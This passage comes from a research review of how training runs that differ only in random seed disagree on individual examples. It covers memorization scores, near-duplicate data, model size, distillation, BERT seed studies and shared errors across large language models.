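The models could complete text that the researchers had removed because near-duplicates remained in the training data. The researchers searched the data for a few randomly chosen completions and found close variants of every one. One was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which still appeared in versions with small changes in wording or punctuation. When the researchers used stricter filters, the texts that the models could still complete were increasingly simple patterns, such as an alphabetical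 index or a slide title repeated at the start of its transcript.

This shift may explain why the overlap was highest under the 10-token filter. Almost any run can continue "A, B, C, D". Under the 20-token filter, more of the completions may have depended on imperfect copies, which only some runs could use successfully.

The experiment measures recall through related text, not recall of a passage that every run had seen. The targets were also unusual, because the researchers chose ones that a single base model had completed. They did not retrain that model on the unfiltered data, so the results do not show how many of its 151,598 completions a run with another seed would also have produced.

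Requiring an exact match may also overstate the differences between runs, because a run that gets one token wrong fails just like a run that produces something unrelated. When the researchers accepted completions within an edit distance of five tokens, the share of targets completed by the first run rose from 40% to 54%. They did not report how much this looser rule would increase the overlap between runs.

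Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, confirmed in another model that training on related text can produce exact completions of sequences the model never saw verbatim. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences this way. To save compute, they ran this and nine other experiments within one training run, so the results cannot show which completions depend on the seed.

### Measuring the effect of a single document

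Zhang and colleagues adapted Feldman and Zhang's memorization score to language models so they could test whether a model's success on a passage depends on having seen it. Their version, counterfactual memorization, uses the accuracy of next-token predictions on a document.

They used about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, so each document was in the training set of about 100 models and absent from about 300.

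Both very easy and very hard documents can have low memorization scores. Models predict a standard stock-market report well whether or not they were trained on that copy, because many others are nearly identical. They predict badly formatted text poorly even after training on it. Documents of intermediate difficulty therefore had the highest scores. With interpolating classifiers, by contrast, the hardest examples always have the highest scores.

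Text with the highest scores was often in capital letters, in several languages or laid out as a table. News reports of specific events had the next highest scores. The capital letters and foreign words resemble the tokens on which Fehlauer and colleagues found the most divergence, such as "LEY" and "äll". Text with little similar text in the training data may both require memorization and lead models trained from different seeds to make different predictions, but the two studies used different models and neither tested this connection.

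Estimating the effect of a single example takes many runs, as it does with image classifiers. To find out how many models were enough, Zhang and colleagues split the 400 models into separate groups and compared the groups' rankings of the documents. The correlation between rankings began to level off near 1 with 96 models per group, and they describe the rankings as starting to converge at 192.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) seems to contradict this, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between rankings from just three seeds. But that study used a single trained model to estimate how each training example affected the model's prediction for that same example, without retraining on different subsets. It also tested sentiment classification, a much simpler task than predicting text. Its rankings were reproducible, but they may not match the results of removing the examples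 and retraining.

The traces that individual examples leave in a model can also be unstable across training runs. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes training 128 models on random halves of 16.8 million examples. The researchers used a statistical test to guess, from a model's outputs, whether it had trained on a given example. Averaged over examples, the test correctly identified a training example in 54.3% of the models trained on it. For an example with exactly that rate, the test would give different results for two such models almost half the time. The models' other training data also differed, so the seed was not the only cause of these differences.

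### Which passages and facts might depend on the seed

Repetition makes a passage easier for a model to recite but lowers the passage's counterfactual memorization score. Among news articles with at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between that score and the number of near-duplicates. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) call the memorization of duplicated sequences "recitation" and the memorization of rare ones "recollection".

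Runs with different seeds should differ most in reciting passages of intermediate frequency, because every run will probably recall a text that appears thousands of times and few will recall one that appears once. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization* found that a 160-million-parameter Pythia model memorized some but not all sequences that appeared about once every 10,000 to 100,000 training examples. The comparison was within one model, so it suggests that seeds might differ in this range but doesn't show that they do. Van der Wal and colleagues propose using PolyPythias to study memorization, and its ten runs per model size could test this prediction.

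A new seed reshuffles the training data, which could contribute to such differences, but finished models do not seem to mainly remember whatever they saw last. *Pythia* (2023) found that the sequences its models had memorized were spread about evenly through training. Recency does have a temporary effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a model predicts a batch of text much better just after training on it, then loses much of the improvement. Order could still matter for individual passages in less regular ways.

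The initial weights also have a lasting effect. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that an untrained language model is already biased toward some tokens, and that these biases depend on the seed. The researchers could still detect them at any later point in training by feeding the model random inputs and examining which parts of its final internal representation responded most strongly. Models that shared an initialization were only weakly correlated, but more strongly than unrelated models, and this difference can identify where a model came from. It does not show whether the biases affect which passages a model recalls.

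Facts are harder to compare than passages because a model may know a fact without being able to recite any sentence that states it. Bordt and Pawelczyk added texts about fictional entities to the training data and, every 1,000 steps, adjusted how often the texts appeared so that the model would gradually learn the facts. At the end of training, the model answered 25% of the questions about these entities correctly. Because there was only one run, we can't tell whether a model trained with another seed would have answered the same questions correctly.

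## Whether larger models disagree less on difficult examples

Few experiments vary both model size and random seed and compare predictions on individual examples. More often, researchers have measured how memorization changes with size or how often different models make the same mistakes, neither of which is the same as disagreement between runs.

### A smaller tail or a more sharply divided one

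Suppose many runs of a small network classify 1,000 held-out images into ten classes. Every run classifies the same 700 correctly. For each of the other 300, half of the runs give the correct label and the other half all give the same wrong one. Two runs then disagree on 15% of the images, and the average memorization score of an interpolating network would be 0.15.

A larger network might predict 150 of the 300 difficult images reliably, with no change on the other 150. The tail would then be half as large, and both averages would fall by half.

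The 300 images might instead split into 150 that every run of the larger network gets right and 150 that every run gets wrong. Average memorization is still 0.15, but no image has a score between 0 and 1. If the runs all give the same wrong label to each image they miss, they no longer disagree. If they spread their answers evenly over the nine wrong labels, two runs disagree on 13.3% of the 1,000 images, nearly as many as before. Average memorization is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether the larger network's runs have converged.

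### Memorization at different depths

In 2023, Lukasik and colleagues used Feldman and Zhang's method to measure how memorization scores change with model size. For each combination of dataset and network, they trained 400 models on random 70% subsets of the training data, so each example was absent from the subsets of about 120 models. On CIFAR-100, they used ResNets with 8 to 110 layers.

The average score rose with depth up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. The score is the accuracy on an image when it is in the training set minus the accuracy when it is withheld, and both accuracies improved with depth. In shallow networks, training accuracy rose faster, which widened the gap. Once a network fits nearly every training label, training accuracy can barely rise further while held-out accuracy keeps improving, so the gap narrows.

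| Layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| 14 | 82% | 65% | 17 points |
| 20 | 90% | 67% | 23 points |
| 32 | 98% | 69% | 29 points |
| 56 | 100% | 71% | 29 points |
| 110 | 100% | 73% | 27 points |

The gap between training and test accuracy should be close to the average memorization score, because a withheld training image is much like a test image. In these figures the gap is widest at 32 to 56 layers rather than at 20, so the exact turning point is uncertain, but both measures rise and then fall slightly.

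On ImageNet, where no network fitted all the training labels, average memorization kept rising with network size. So whether larger classifiers memorize more or less on average depends on whether the smaller ones already fitted the data.

The distribution of memorization scores also changes with network size, which the average does not show. Most scores lie near 0 or 1, and Lukasik and colleagues found that this split became more pronounced as networks grew deeper or wider. Larger networks correctly classified more images without training on them, but there were also more images that they got right only after training on them. Two measures of difficulty that take less compute, the network's average confidence during training and its prediction depth, correlate with the memorization score but did not show the split.

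Larger networks can do better on outliers withheld from training. In a small artificial experiment, Lukasik and colleagues trained networks on points arranged in rings, with a few outliers of one class in the middle, and left out one of the outliers. The smaller network learned separate regions around the outliers it had seen. With several different seeds, the larger one enclosed them in a single region, which was more likely to include the missing point.

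### Whether most examples are memorized less

According to the paper's abstract, most examples "experience decreased memorisation under larger models". The paper's count for CIFAR-100 does not support this. The count sorts training images by how their scores change from the shallowest network to the deepest, ignoring changes below a threshold.

| Change in memorization score | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 |
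|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Increase | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Decrease | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Increase, then decrease | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

Increases outnumber decreases at both thresholds. Decreases total 46.1% at the lower threshold and 29.2% at the higher one, even if they include every image whose score rises and then falls. Lukasik and colleagues repeat the claim in the abstract of their 2024 version. It would be correct only at the lower threshold, and only for images whose scores change noticeably.

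However, the number of images whose scores increased does not measure how many became harder to predict. An 8-layer network fits only 66% of its training labels, so an image's score can rise because deeper networks fit its label, even if their accuracy on the image when it is withheld stays the same. Only accuracy on withheld images matters for disagreement on withheld examples.

Lukasik and colleagues therefore also looked at images that 20-layer networks already fitted. Memorization scores for some of these images still rose between 20 and 110 layers, meaning the deeper networks predicted the given label less often when they had not trained on the image. Many of these images were ambiguous or mislabeled. The researchers suggest that when an image has two defensible labels, small networks tend to predict the easier one and large networks shift toward the harder one. Memorization would then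 rise with size if the dataset gives the easier label and fall if it gives the harder one.

### What a rising score means for disagreement

The paper lists the most common predictions for some of the images whose scores changed most. These predictions must come from networks that had not trained on the image, since the 110-layer networks fit their training labels. If the figures listed with the predictions are the shares of runs that chose each label, they give approximate disagreement rates.

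| Given label | 20 layers | 110 layers | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow tree | Willow tree 74%, forest 21% | Forest 75%, willow tree 20% | 41%, then 40% |
| Telephone | Telephone 50%, television 40% | Television 88%, telephone 9% | 59%, then 22% |
| Shark | Shark 78%, dolphin 15% | Shark 40%, dolphin 32%, whale 21% | 37%, then 69% |
| Bowl | Bowl 34%, clock 29%, plate 15% | Bowl 87%, plate 6% | About 76%, then 24% |

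Memorization scores rose for the willow tree, the telephone and the shark, but disagreement stayed the same for the willow tree, fell by more than half for the telephone and nearly doubled for the shark. For the bowl, both memorization and disagreement fell.

These examples are hand-picked extremes, and the runs differed in their training subsets as well as their seeds. If the figures are average probabilities rather than shares of runs, the rates also include uncertainty common to all runs. The table shows what can happen to disagreement as memorization rises, but not how often each outcome occurs.

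The same ambiguity affects the images with scores near 1. For one image labeled "forest", the networks predicted "road" every time at both depths, so the runs agreed on an answer that counts as wrong. For another "forest" image, the 110-layer networks predicted "spider" 51% of the time, "lobster" 17% and "table" 12%. Both images have a held-out accuracy near 0 and therefore almost the same memorization score.

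An increase in the number of images with scores near 0 must reduce disagreement, because runs can't disagree much on those images. An increase in the number with high scores could reduce disagreement or increase it. This is an inference from the scores, since Lukasik and colleagues did not measure disagreement between runs. Average disagreement probably fell, because it tends to track test error, which fell from 33% at 20 layers to 27% at 110. Even so, disagreement on the hardest images may not have fallen.

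### Distillation

Lukasik and colleagues also tested whether a large network can pass on its better predictions without its memorized labels. They used knowledge distillation, with 110-layer networks as teachers and smaller ones as students. Distillation reduced memorization in 32-layer students, both by lowering training accuracy from 98% to 95% and by raising test accuracy from 69% to 73%.

Almost all of the reduction came from images whose memorization scores increase with network size. These made up 97.2% of the images that the 32-layer students memorized less, compared with 17.5% of all images. Many of them are ambiguous or mislabeled. For the willow tree, the large network may assign some probability to "forest", so the student does not have to assign the image entirely to one class.

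32-layer networks also memorized less when they learned from other 32-layer networks, so the teacher does not have to be larger than the student. A larger teacher does not always improve the student's accuracy. A 20-layer student reached 67% test accuracy without distillation, 71% with a 56-layer teacher, and 64% with a 110-layer teacher.

Distilled networks that learn from the same softened labels should agree more on withheld examples, as Allen-Zhu and Li's apparently did. But distilled networks no longer fit every training label, so two of them could also disagree on images they both trained on.

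Distillation has a similar effect on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that wider and deeper models memorized their training images earlier and more strongly. Student models distilled from them memorized far less while producing images of comparable quality.

### BERT at five sizes

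Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct evidence on size and seeds in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They pretrained BERT from scratch at five sizes, from 4 layers (Mini) to 24 (Large), with ten pretraining seeds per size. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a specific task) five times per task, to get 50 models per size and task.

Their main task was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows how often two models of the same size disagreed on an example. The error rates and the last column follow from the variances that Zhong and colleagues report.

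| Size | Error rate | Differ, new fine-tuning seed only | Differ, new pretraining seed | Chance that another run repeats an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 25.6% | 7.2% | 10.7% | 79% |
| Small | 23.2% | 7.2% | 10.7% | 77% |
| Medium | 21.1% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 74% |
| Base | 18.7% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 72% |
| Large | 16.1% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 69% |

Error fell by more than a third from Mini to Large, but differences between pretraining seeds hardly changed, and differences between fine-tuning seeds grew. Accuracy over the whole test set varied between runs by only 0.2 to 0.3 points at every size.

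Larger models mostly eliminated errors that smaller models made in every run. The chance that two runs with different seeds were both wrong fell from 20.3% to 11.1%, while the chance that exactly one was wrong stayed near 10%. As a result, a larger share of the remaining errors depended on the seed. BERT did not become more sharply divided in the sense of the example with 1,000 images. Many examples that nearly every run had failed became easier, and about as many as before were right in some runs and wrong in others.

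The disagreement rates are almost exactly twice the variances in correctness, so they apparently include only pairs in which one model was right and the other wrong, not pairs that chose different wrong answers. Since both models were wrong about half as often at the largest size, a count of all differing answers might have fallen more than the reported rates.

Zhong and colleagues also asked whether the seeds matter more for larger models on examples of equal difficulty. If a share *p* of runs gets an example right, the total variance in correctness is *p*(1 − *p*) for a model of any size, so size can change only how that variance is divided between pretraining and fine-tuning. On MNLI, pretraining accounted for less of the variance in larger models at every level of difficulty, and fine-tuning accounted for more. Across tasks, fine-tuning caused 2 to 8 times as much variance as pretraining,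 and the ratio was higher for larger models.

These BERT models are small by current standards, but many predictions still change between fine-tuning runs in newer models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fine-tuned language models with up to 9 billion parameters on 15 tasks with two possible answers. When they used one random half of the training data instead of the other, about 11% of test predictions flipped. Because the training data differed, this result doesn't measure the seed's effect alone.

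### Examples that larger models get wrong

Training noise makes it hard to tell whether a larger model is really worse on a particular example. When Zhong and colleagues compared one Base model with one Large model, the Large model was worse on 4.5% of examples and better on 7%. But two Base models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different results on more than 8%.

They therefore compared accuracy on each example over many runs, in three steps:

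1. For each example, subtract the share of small models that get it right from the share of large models that do. Count the examples on which accuracy drops by at least a chosen amount.
2. Put half of the small models and half of the large ones in one group and the rest in another. Any difference between these mixed groups is noise, so count the drops of the same size between them.
3. Subtract the second count from the first. The result is a lower bound on the share of examples that large models really do worse on.

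The five fine-tuned versions of each pretrained model were combined into one to keep the runs independent. From Mini to Large, accuracy dropped by at least 40 points on 4.22% of MNLI examples. Noise accounted for 0.35 percentage points of that, so Large was worse on at least 3.87% of examples, although its overall accuracy was about 10 points higher. Across MNLI and two other tasks, film-review sentiment and duplicate-question detection, the lower bound on the share of examples where Large was worse ranged from 1% to 4%.

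For 0.91% of MNLI examples, accuracy dropped by at least 90 points from Mini to Large, so Mini was almost always right and Large almost always wrong. Noise would almost never produce such a drop. To find out whether wrong labels were responsible, one of the researchers examined a mixture of these examples and ordinary ones without knowing which were which.

| Task | Label wrong, large drop | Label wrong, other examples | Label correct, large drop | Label correct, other examples |
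|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9% | 5% | 66% | 86% |
| Film reviews | 10% | 0% | 55% | 88% |
| Duplicate questions | 10% | 1% | 60% | 87% |

The remaining labels were debatable or hard to assess. Wrong and debatable labels were more common among the examples with large drops, much as they were among the images that larger networks memorized more in Lukasik and colleagues' study. But most of the labels were correct, and Zhong and colleagues found no pattern that explained why the larger models failed on those examples.

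The large models hardly disagree about many of these examples. The review and question tasks have only two labels, so runs that are almost always wrong must almost always give the same answer. Small models also agree with each other, but on the right answer. If accuracy falls gradually as size increases, the runs should disagree most at some size in between.

The changes also depend partly on the example. Among examples that Medium models got right equally often, those where accuracy had improved from Mini to Medium tended to see it improve again from Medium to Large. The correlations were modest, between 0.03 and 0.33.

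### Memorized text in larger language models

Language models can also disagree on their own training data, so it matters how much of that data models of each size can recite. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* tested exact recall of 32-token passages in six model families, with models from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Within a family, the share of memorized passages rose steadily with size.

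Memorization rates depended on model family as well as size, differing by up to 100 times between families. StarCoder, which trained only on code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%. OLMo 3 is more capable than OLMo 2 but memorized a smaller share of its training text at the same sizes. The paper attributes this smaller share to OLMo 3's larger training set.

Ordinary prose also made up a larger share of the memorized text in larger models. The Pythia models mostly memorized code, mathematics and similarly rigid text, but the share of prose grew from 5.5% at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion. It grew from 21.9% at 3 billion to 28.1% at 13 billion in the OpenLLaMA family, and from 44.7% at 7 billion to 47.7% at 32 billion in OLMo 3. Larger models in a family also memorized sequences made of less frequent tokens. They therefore seem to memorize less predictable text in addition to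 templates.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) finds that the total amount a model memorizes levels off once the training set exceeds the model's capacity, so with more data the model memorizes less about each example. Two runs with the same capacity could in principle memorize different details, but the experiment does not test this.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimates how much training on a particular text improves a model's later predictions of that text. The effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger Pythia models. The pattern of these effects in the 12-billion-parameter model was predictable from the 410-million-parameter model, but less so from the two smallest models. The learning rate and the order of the data, which depends on the seed, also affected the pattern.

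Larger models do not always memorize more. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on student essays, medical cases and invented job applications that contained private details. To measure memorization, they compared each model's probability for a private detail with that of a second model trained on the other half of the data. Model size had no consistent effect on memorization when training stopped at the lowest error on new examples. With further training, memorization kept growing until about ten times as many epochs. Stopping early reduced memorization least for rare details that were hard to predict from the surrounding text.

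The effect of size can also be small. *Captured by Captions* (2025) studies CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with their captions. The paper's memorization score, which differs from Feldman's, averaged 0.457 for a large version of CLIP and 0.438 for a smaller one. The score varied much more with caption accuracy, averaging 0.586 for wrong captions and 0.440 for correct ones.

Larger models can memorize more without disagreeing more. Suppose 10% of small runs can recite a certain passage, 50% of medium-sized runs can, and 90% of large ones can. Two runs of the same size then differ on whether they can recite it 18%, 50% and 18% of the time, so disagreement rises and then falls. A rarer passage that no small run could recite may be recited by 10% of large runs, which adds a new disagreement. Increasing model size therefore changes which passages the runs disagree on, and total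 disagreement could rise or fall depending on how many passages only some runs can recite.

Experiments with repeated seeds have not yet shown whether larger models disagree less on difficult examples. Larger Pythia models reconverge faster late in training, but that result is for predictions on new text. The experiment that removed passages from the training data repeated pretraining at only one model size. The PolyPythias runs could answer the question for models of up to 410 million parameters.

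### Shared errors among capable models

Researchers have much more data on models from different developers than on repeated runs of one model. Two large studies in 2025 found that capable models tend to make the same mistakes. Both studies compared models with different training data, architectures and later tuning, so neither measured the effect of the random seed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on another leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

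Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Some models that look independent may therefore share more of their origins than is publicly known.

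Goel and colleagues designed a measure called CAPA, which corrects for chance agreement with the same formula as Cohen's kappa but also uses the models' probabilities. Observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 80% accurate on questions with ten options, chance agreement is about 0.644. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.30.

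Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both of their question sets. The trend was steeper for models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. Question difficulty does not fully explain the trend, since similarity was nearly the same on easy and hard questions and only slightly higher on the hardest. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which does not adjust for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

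Newer work also finds shared errors in current models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Such errors are concentrated in a small number of questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that in each of two question sets, all 15 failed on the same 3% or so of questions. On one set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46, but explaining how often all 15 failed together would require a correlation of 0.88. The estimates are rough because they are based on only 16 questions in one set and 6 in the other.

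Highly capable models do not always make the same errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of other leading models had correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 with each other.

Faulty answer keys could produce part of the trend. If the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, capable models will tend to answer those questions correctly and all be marked wrong. Such questions can make up at most 6% of the apparent errors of a model with a 50% error rate, but up to 30% for a model with a 10% error rate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists errors in the key, similar training text, and features of the questions as possible causes of the strong correlations it found between models' numerical estimates.

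Repeated runs of a single model can show the opposite trend. Goel and colleagues found that similarity between different models also rises with capability under error consistency, a simpler measure that considers only whether each model is right or wrong and adjusts for accuracy. Calculated from the MNLI results of Zhong and colleagues, error consistency between two seeds falls from 0.72 for the smallest BERT models to 0.63 for the largest. The two trends are compatible because different models start with little in common and can become more alike by learning from similar data. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, CAPA was only about 0.01 to 0.17 between some of the model families that Goel and colleagues compared. Runs of a single model already share all their data, but chance still makes them disagree on examples they have not mastered.
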